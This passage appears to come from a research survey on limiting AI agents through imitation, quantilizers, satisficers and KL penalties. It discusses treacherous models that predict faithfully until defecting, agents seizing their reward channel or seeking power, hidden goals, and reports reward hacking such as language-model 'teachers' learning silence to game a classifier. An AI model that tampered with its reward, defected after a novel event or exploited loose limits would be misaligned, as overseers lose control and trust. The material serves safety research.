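As long as the true model is in the set, the probability that the imitator takes an action without asking is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Including the times it asks, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. In the example, the imitator takes a break with probability 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, which is 1.2 times the technician's 0.1. Over ten steps with θ at most 0.2, a sequence of actions is at most 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.

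Cohen and colleagues prove three main results. Let w be the starting weight of the true model.

- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model never leaves the set.
- The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³, where |A| is the number of possible actions. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.
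- If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, there is a limit on how likely the imitator can make it while the true model stays in the set. This limit approaches 0 as the demonstrator's probability does.

The last result requires that neither the world nor the demonstrator responds differently to an action because the imitator chose it. The limit also shrinks extremely slowly as the demonstrator's probability of causing the event falls. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the limit is informative for an event within 1,000 steps only if that probability is below about 10^(−7,000,000). The theorem is more useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because the limit is then 0.

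The algorithm may do far better than these bounds. If the travel agent's half-million models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator asked the demonstrator fewer than 500 times. Cohen and colleagues consider their assumptions a greater weakness than the loose bounds. The true policy has to be among the models, which is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator, and designers have to choose α without knowing w. They think it's plausible that a model close enough to the true policy would be sufficient, but they haven't proved it.

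### Models that wait for the right moment

A demonstrator-model could be treacherous, meaning that it predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a wrong prediction would serve some goal of its own. Past data can't expose such a model because it hasn't yet made a mistake. Cohen presented the querying imitator as an answer to this problem in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If the true model is also in the set, it gives the harmful action a low probability. The imitator then probably asks the demonstrator, whose answer is evidence against the treacherous model.

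Paul Christiano replied that this could take too many questions. Suppose 999 treacherous models start with the same weight as the true one, and each turns treacherous at a different decision. The imitator has to ask at all 999 decisions, and each answer eliminates only one model. If each answer eliminated half the models, ten answers would be enough. Cohen accepted the example but found it far-fetched. He expected most wrong models to fail early on ordinary predictions, and many treacherous ones to turn treacherous at the same important moments.

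Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer questions. It applies when the demonstrator chooses between two actions and never chooses at random. Let ε be the most weight that all treacherous models together could have, and δ the least that the true model could have. The imitator acts alone if the models favoring one action outweigh the others by more than ε, since treacherous models couldn't have reversed the result. It also acts alone if every remaining model agrees, and otherwise it asks. This takes roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 17 if ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. Christiano agreed that the rule works in this case, but thought ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more, which would make the rule useless.

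The size of that ratio depends partly on whether treacherous models can be simpler than the true one. Cohen argued that a treacherous model must compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate, so a model that computes only the first should be simpler. Christiano answered that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

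Christiano had earlier raised the worry that intelligent beings in another universe could broadcast data matching our world, which is similar to the worry about aliens in the discussion of BoMAI. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that such beings would first have to pick our world from all the worlds worth influencing. A model that picks our world the same way, without any beings, would be simpler and fit the data equally well.

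In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former skeptic concedes that the argument has some force for an idealized predictor that prefers short programs. Such a predictor doesn't assume that it runs on a computer on an inhabited planet, so its description of the world has to specify this. The beings in the argument care only about worlds with decision-makers, so a model that includes them already contains some of that information. But their universe would also have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enormous computing power. The author guesses that the problem won't arise in practice. The dispute remains open because nobody can measure these description lengths.

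Christiano also noted that efficient systems such as neural networks will probably run one model most of the time. The querying rule compares several models, and running them all could multiply the computation needed for each decision. He also questioned whether waiting for the demonstrator is always safe, especially if many systems stop to ask at once.

### Would a good imitation seize control?

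Cohen and Hutter's main argument for the safety of imitation doesn't depend on a particular algorithm. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating humans extremely badly, while an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

In April 2024, a critic objected to this in the comments on a forum post by Grilo (2024), also titled *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The critic argued that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, so history doesn't show what they would do if they could. The critic would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. A defender answered that people usually gain power gradually and lose interest in more once they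 have enough. The critic agreed that imitators were probably safe, but on the grounds that they would lack the power to take over.

This objection is a reason to choose demonstrators carefully. The 2022 argument still doesn't apply, because the imitator would be copying a person's ambition and would have no reward to protect.

Running many fast copies makes rare behavior more important. Suppose a demonstrator would try to seize control with a probability of one in a million per working year. A company that ran 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed would get 500,000 working years in one year. If the copies acted independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 39%. The defender expected that many imitators would limit what any one of them could do. But copies of the same person would tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so the others might join the attempt. The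 demonstrator has also never lived as one of 10,000 fast copies, so the data are a poor guide to what the copies would do.

Other critics think a dangerous goal could arise inside the imitator. Good prediction may require a part of the program that decides what to pay attention to, and that part might seize resources to predict more accurately. This resembles reward intervention, with accuracy in place of reward. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part needs to model only how its choices affect the computation that produces the prediction. A model in which those choices also affect the outside world would be more complex, and no evidence would support it.

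A related worry is that an imitator of people who plan must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. An imitator might simulate someone planning to manufacture computers without sending any of the emails in the plan. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn "achieve this goal as well as possible" because that is simpler than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success, so the data would count against the simpler rule.

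They also discuss a neural network with a hidden goal that imitates well during training so it can act on the goal later. During training, the part with the goal would be useful only for letting the network's imitation of a human through. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so they expect training to replace the part. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument" and that it depends on the network's design.

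### Can an imitator surpass its demonstrator?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect that a system trained purely by imitation will become more capable than the people it imitates. Cohen and Hutter's paper on the pessimistic agent gives this as the main reason to prefer that agent to an imitator.

An imitator can still get more done than its demonstrator by working faster or in many copies. It could also be more reliable. If a demonstrator picks the best action 60% of the time in every situation, a system that always takes the demonstrator's most likely action will always pick the best one. This system no longer imitates the demonstrator exactly, but it only takes actions that the demonstrator would take more than half the time in the same situation.

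*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking a predictor what people would do under conditions that haven't occurred, such as a future with more skilled researchers. The predictor could then produce better work than anyone in its data could, but only work that some conceivable human could do.

Researchers disagree about whether imitation can capture how people learn, as when someone who starts a project confused comes to understand it deeply after a year. In one forum debate, a skeptic proposed training a network on records of the chess program AlphaZero as it improved from beginner to grandmaster, then asking the network to keep improving without further training. The skeptic was sure this would fail, and thought imitating a person's learning over months would fail for the same reason. The other side thought future imitators could do both, provided the chess imitator could also play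 about as many games as AlphaZero did.

Developers could add a separate learning method, but the agent would no longer be a pure imitator. The skeptic gave the example of a Pac-Man agent that copies players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then learns to maximize the score, it will soon stop being kind.

### Language models after pretraining

Language models start out as imitators. Cohen told Hear This Idea that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 only imitated, whereas ChatGPT also tries to maximize a reward. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues describe all the leading language models of 2025 as reward-seeking agents that training keeps close to a predictor. The claim that imitators have no incentive to intervene in their own reward therefore doesn't cover these models.

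Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without heavily burdening imitation learners. To apply such a rule, regulators would need to know how developers trained a system after it learned to predict text.

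## Quantilizers and other agents that optimize only mildly

An accurate imitator covers the camera lens no more often than the person it copies, but it usually works no better than that person. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the best few percent of those a trusted source might take, accepting a limited amount of extra risk in exchange for better results. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

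### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a utility function, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability. For example, γ(a) might be the probability that a human would take action a. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a total base probability of q.
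3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The agent takes each action a in this top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and every other action with probability 0, except that the action at the cutoff may be only partly included. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it increasingly resembles an agent that always takes the best action with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

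*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that shows why a moderate q can help. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) imagines a prompt with three possible answers, the third of which exploits a flaw in the reward:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
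| Second | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximizer always gives the third answer, which has an acceptability of 0.4. An imitator's answers have an average acceptability of 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives the third answer 4% of the time and the first answer otherwise, so it averages 0.88. With q = 0.02, it always gives the third answer.

### The bound on cost

Let c(a) be any harm that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never negative. A quantilizer never takes an action with a probability above γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

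expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

The designers don't need to know what c is. Suppose one base action in a million is a drastic intervention, such as seizing the camera. With q = 0.01, the chance that the agent intervenes is at most one in 10,000 per decision, even if intervening has the highest expected utility. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance that it intervenes at least once is at most 10%, provided that the base rate stays at one in a million whatever the agent has already done. By 10,000 decisions, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

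The same reasoning applies to the experiment with the sheet of paper. A quantilizer runs it at most 1/q times as often as the base would, however much the agent could learn from it. A more capable agent may see more clearly that intervening would increase its reward, but this can't raise the probability above the limit.

### When a quantilizer is the best choice

Suppose the designers require that the expected cost be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution γ, whatever the cost function is. The cost function might be positive for only one action, which could be any action, so no action a may have a probability above γ(a)/q. Expected utility is highest when the highest-ranked actions get as much probability as this limit allows. A quantilizer assigns probability this way, so no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility.

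Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when this guarantee is the right one to want. Carey splits true performance into the reward the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out, and assumes the hidden part averages at least −k in human demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected written reward minus k/q.

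For example, suppose k is 0.002 and the written reward averages 0.70 over all demonstrations, 0.80 over the top 10% and 0.85 over the top 1%. The guaranteed performance is about 0.70 for an imitator, 0.78 for q = 0.1 and 0.65 for q = 0.01. Beyond some point, lowering q increases the possible hidden losses more than it increases the reward.

If the hidden part can also add without limit, large gains may hide large losses in the average over demonstrations. Suppose the base chooses evenly between two actions whose hidden parts are +1,000 and −1,000. They average 0, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may always choose the action that loses 1,000. Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee in this case. If losses are limited but gains aren't, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating, not from anything in between. Taylor had also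 found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

### One draw per plan or one per step

An agent that acts many times can quantilize once, by choosing a whole policy, or separately at each step. The factor 1/q applies to the agent's entire behavior if it quantilizes once, but can compound to 1/qⁿ over n steps if it quantilizes at each one.

Suppose that seizing the camera takes 20 steps, and that the base takes the required action half the time at each step. The base completes the sequence about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses among whole policies with q = 0.5 completes it at most about twice in a million. One that quantilizes at every step with the same q could complete it every time, because the required action could always be in the top half. None of the 20 actions would look unusual, so the earlier figure of 10% applies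 only to interventions that stay rare at each decision. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action, and earlier choices don't affect later ones, quantilizing at every step still multiplies the base's expected harm by at most 1/q.

Quantilizing over whole policies is safer than quantilizing each task separately, but it loses most of the improvement on long jobs. If a job has 100 separate tasks and the base is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1 on each, its average score is 0.5. A policy from the top 1% averages only about 0.58 per task, because hardly any policy in the base does well on all of them. Quantilizing each task separately with q = 0.01 gives an average of 0.995.

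### What the base distribution has to supply

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also asks where trusted distributions come from. If designers learn one from human behavior, the bound depends on how accurate the learned model is. If people would choose a dangerous plan once in a million times, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times weaker.

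The limit of γ(a)/q applies to good actions as well as bad ones, so a quantilizer can't often do what the base almost never does. Suppose the base solves a hard problem honestly once in 100,000 attempts and intervenes in its reward once in a million. Interventions score highest, honest solutions come next, and everything else scores poorly:

| q | Intervenes | Solves the problem | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
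| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.89% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Designers have to lower q to get useful work, but lowering it raises the share of interventions in the top fraction. This tradeoff gets worse as the problem gets harder. If the base finds an honest solution only once in 10 million attempts, interventions are ten times as common as solutions, so a quantilizer that solves the problem 5% of the time intervenes 50% of the time. The protection therefore holds when the agent gets better at predicting, but fails when designers demand results far beyond what the base can produce.

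Staying near the base distribution helps little when the reward overrates a bad output that the base already produces often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs and a base whose true reward averages 0.31. When the proxy reward overrated rare bad outputs, a method that could shift the distribution only a limited amount ended with a true reward of 0.60. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the same kind of method could lower the true reward to 0.04.

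*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information designers can supply, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent stays close enough to a base distribution. This second result supports mild optimization in principle, but it doesn't identify that proxy.

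### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Without assumptions about where the errors are, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. The paper proves that, in general, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

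They then assume that few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. A reward maximizer can still do almost as badly as possible, since the state it likes best may be corrupt. So can an agent that treats the reward only as evidence of the true reward. Their quantilizing agent instead visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If a fraction f of the states is corrupt, the best δ is 1 − √f, and the average loss per step is at most

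1 − (1 − √f)²

With 1,000 states and one of them corrupt, δ is about 0.97. At least 32 states qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of settling on the corrupt one. Otherwise it earns at least 0.97 per step. Its average loss is therefore at most about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid. One corrupt tile appeared to pay 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles paid 0.9. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs:

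| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

An agent that picked evenly among the corrupt and goal tiles would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72. Most of the quantilizing agents came close to these averages, but the one with the higher δ did badly when there was only one goal tile. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent stays on whichever tile it picks.

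This agent visits every state before it chooses, including the corrupt ones. This is harmless in a grid, but an agent that took control of its reward even once might never give it up. The theory also assumes that the agent can't change which states are corrupt. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies may not help, because many of them may be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more complicated agent that spreads its choice over the states that supply the reward, but they consider it impractical to build. They suggest that policies for hijacking the reward may be rare, because hijacking requires a deliberate sequence of actions.

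### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard games. In each, the reward given to the agent differed from the true score:

| Game | Human demonstrations | Reward given to the agent | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell instead of walking |
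| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The true score in Video Pinball subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to copy only the best-scoring demonstrations, with five runs for each value of q from 0.5 to 0.01.

The quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the reward maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory suggests the reverse, since only Video Pinball met the condition that the hidden part of the score can only subtract. One possible reason is a shortage of data, as the top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 games in Hopper but only 4 in Video Pinball. These were small systems trained in 2019, and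 none could interfere with how it received its reward.

### Satisficers and agents with a target

The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" to mean aiming for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. In the example of the magic box and the camera, suppose honest work earns 0.7, seizing the camera earns 1, and the level is 0.6. Both plans reach the level, so whether the agent seizes the camera depends on which plan it considers first, or on chance, because nothing in the rule counts against drastic plans. A quantilizer, in contrast, takes such plans at most 1/q times as often as the base does.

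If the level is 0.8, seizing the camera is the only acceptable plan. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) found that a simple learner never stops exploring when it cannot reach its level. A satisficer whose level is set too high would therefore have a reason to keep looking for unusual sources of reward.

A satisficer might also build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach its target. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely do this if handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution.

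Other agents aim at a target directly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes a deep learning method that adjusts how widely it explores according to its distance from the target, and recommends it for jobs such as managing stock levels. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner whose target can have upper as well as lower limits, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The planner is guaranteed to bring the expected totals within the limits if some policy can do so and the planner's reference policies cover such a result.

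An upper limit removes the incentive to collect ever more reward, but an agent given a target for the expected total can still meet it by sometimes tampering with its reward. If honest work earns 0.7, seizing the camera earns 1 and doing nothing earns 0.4, the agent can hit a target of exactly 0.7 by working. It can also flip a coin to choose between seizing the camera and doing nothing, which averages 0.7 too. The planner does combine actions in this way, choosing one freely and offsetting it with others.

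Dima and colleagues therefore use the remaining freedom to apply safety criteria, such as avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, or staying close to a default policy, which could be learned from people. They recommend letting these criteria influence a random choice instead of optimizing them, because optimizing them could bring back the problems of maximization. Their planner needs an accurate model of its environment, and works only if the environment never returns to an earlier state.

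### Power-seeking without maximizing

An agent with a known utility function may seek power because power is useful for many goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that similar tendencies arise in many agents that don't maximize. In its example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer survives in four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two of the six cases and has an even chance of surviving in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

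"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" calls a decision rule retargetable if, whenever its settings favor one set of outcomes, someone can rearrange the settings so that it favors another. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, then among all the ways to rearrange a utility function's values, at least n times as many make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. For example, n is 2 if death leads to one outcome and survival leads to two. So if reaching most outcomes requires power, most of these rearranged functions favor seeking it. The proof covers maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, agents that pick the best of several random options, and quantilizers.

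For quantilizers, however, the proof assumes a uniform base distribution, which makes every option equally likely. Pac-Man then survives two times out of three even before the outcomes are ranked. If the base instead gives death a probability of 0.98 and each fruit 0.01, survival is so rare that a quantilizer with q = 0.5 survives at most 4% of the time. It therefore favors death under all six assignments, and the tendency disappears.

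The result is therefore consistent with Taylor's bound, which still limits power-seeking to 1/q times its rate under the base distribution. It shows that choosing at random doesn't protect against power-seeking when most of the options require power. The result only counts goals, so it doesn't give the probability that an agent with a particular goal will seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli also expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. A well-known early algorithm never learned to leave the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could direct it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore the whole game can pursue goals in many other rooms.

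### Choosing among a language model's answers

Yu and colleagues tested pessimism on best-of-N, in which a reward model picks the best of N answers from a language model. The reward model can pick an answer only if it appears among the N, and the probability of that is at most N times the answer's base probability. Best-of-N therefore has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If the language model gives a dangerous answer once in a million tries, best-of-16 gives it at most 16 times in a million.

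Even this mild pressure can reduce quality. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Performance got worse once N exceeded 16.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward inevitably rises and then falls in this way under a broad class of selection methods. It introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the stopping point. In the paper's experiments, HedgeTune reduced the damage and gave a better balance between reward and departure from the original model.

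The problem also affects models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as N grows, selection increasingly favors actions whose predicted scores are too high. A softer rule picks at random among the candidates, giving more weight to higher scores, so a single overestimate doesn't determine the choice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same kind of over-optimization when developers train models on rewards or preferences instead of selecting among finished answers.

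All these tests concern mistaken scores on ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often a capable model would try to take over its reward. The bound on best-of-N is also relative to the model that writes the answers, so if that model's earlier training has made tampering common, choosing among only a few of its answers offers little protection.

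## Reward-seeking agents held close to an imitator

Developers of language models have often combined imitation with reward-seeking. They train a base policy to predict what people write, then train the model to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from that policy. If the people in the data would almost never cover the camera lens, the penalty should stop the agent from covering it, even though doing so would bring more reward. The agent should also pass up experiments that the base policy would rarely run, however much it could learn from them.

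### How the penalty works

The usual penalty is KL divergence. For an agent's policy π and a base policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

The divergence is in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is 0 if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the base gives zero probability.

Suppose a technician's only choices are to work or to take a break, and the base policy takes a break 10% of the time. An agent that takes breaks 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.51 nats from the base policy. Now suppose the choices are to work or to cover the lens, and the base policy covers the lens once in a million times. Raising that probability by the same 40 percentage points gives a divergence of 4.85 nats. The penalty for the same increase is therefore much larger when the base policy almost never takes the action.

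Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the agent's objective as expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀), where β is the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes it is

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

where r(a) is the reward for action a. Without the penalty, the best policy for a language model would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly, so developers also need the penalty to keep a model's output varied.

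If honest work earns a reward of 0.7 and covering the lens earns 1, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of covering the lens by about 20, from one in a million to 20 in a million. A β of 0.01 multiplies them by about 10 trillion, so the agent almost always covers the lens. Long tasks require a much larger β. If the agent can cover the lens once and collect the extra 0.3 at each of 1,000 steps, it will do so more than half the time unless β is above about 22.

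A KL limit is also looser than a quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base, and it covers the lens at most 0.01% of the time. An agent limited only to the same divergence could cover the lens 38% of the time.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Designers usually can't measure how far an agent is from a trusted person, only how far it is from a model of that person. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can be infinitely far from the person even when it is very close to the model.

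Suppose the technician would never cover the lens, but an imitator with limited data gives it a probability of 0.001. The divergence of the technician from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the technician, because it sometimes covers the lens. An agent could even cover the lens 5% of the time and still have a divergence of only 0.15 nats from the imitator.

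Training an imitator on human data keeps the divergence of the person from the imitator small. This training penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out something the person does, but only slightly for allowing something the person doesn't do. A reward-seeking agent can then exploit whatever the imitator didn't rule out.

### Why new situations weaken the penalty

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every demonstrator-model a computer could run. A model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in its program. Let E be an event that has never happened before. The proof goes as follows:

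1. Take any demonstrator-model and alter its program so that it behaves as before until E happens, and from then on follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The alteration adds at most Δ bits. Δ is small if E, the reward function and the target level of reward are all easy to describe.
2. The altered model starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so evidence can't change this ratio.
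4. When E happens, the altered models therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total belief. The imitator must give any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.
5. The divergence of the reward-maximizing policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ × ln 2 nats, however long the agent goes on acting.

If Δ is 30, the agent can switch permanently to maximizing reward while diverging from the imitator by at most 21 nats in total. Over a million actions, that averages about 0.00002 nats per action, so a limit that looks strict for each action may not prevent the switch. The agent can imitate people until E happens, which adds no divergence, and then use all the divergence the limit allows. The bound doesn't depend on what the imitated people would do, so it holds even if they are entirely trustworthy.

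The pessimistic agent treats similar altered models as a reason for caution, so it avoids causing unprecedented events. For an agent held close to an imitator, the altered models instead allow it to act.

More training data barely helps, because it affects the bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. Reaching a particular step counts as an event, so after a billion steps, the agent will soon reach step 2^30, which is new and takes only a few symbols to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

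Limiting the total probability the agent can shift would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Under a 10% limit, an agent could cover the lens 10% of the time even if its base policy perfectly copied a technician who never would. A finite KL limit would rule this out, so the weakness in the theorem comes from the imitator's uncertainty.

The theorem shows that a policy can earn nearly maximal reward while staying within the allowed distance from the imitator. Such a policy is dangerous only if earning that much reward requires something like taking control of the reward, as the 2022 argument implies. No real computer could run the ideal imitator, and nobody knows what Δ would be for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues still consider the result a reason for concern because the ideal imitator fails by being careful and open-minded, qualities that developers are trying to strengthen in predictors.

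### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this reasoning on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student. The unmodified base model played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. The agent's reward was a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

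The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. The penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

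The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budgets on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model also assigned a high probability to silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Those with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to do this and were silent less consistently.

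GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with less freedom to seek reward:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

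A budget of 10 nats is enough to select a kind of conversation that the base model produces about once in 22,000. The researchers doubt that real teachers are silent in this way even that often, so the agents were probably further from real people than from the base model. When they doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often. The researchers recommend that developers track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

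The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behavior while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned reward. The agents were also much too weak to consider interfering with the classifier.

### A pessimistic base policy

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one, which asks for help when plausible models give different predictions. If the true model is among the plausible ones, this imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so an agent within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the person.

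In the earlier example with two models of the technician, an imitator that averaged them covered the lens 8% of the time, and a reward-seeking agent with a budget of about 0.61 nats could raise this to 50%. The pessimistic imitator assigns zero probability to covering the lens, so no finite budget allows it. The researchers describe this as changing the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

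The drawback is that the agent can't always act. In the same example, the pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.8. Acting anyway would use at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, of the agent's budget each time, so 100 such decisions would use up a budget of 20 nats. If the plausible models disagreed completely, every action would have a probability of 0, and the agent would have no permitted action.

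The agent must therefore be able to stop and ask a person to choose, and people might have to remain available indefinitely. Nobody has found a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator for a large language model. Several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

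### Rewards with extreme errors

The penalty can also fail when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true utility plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

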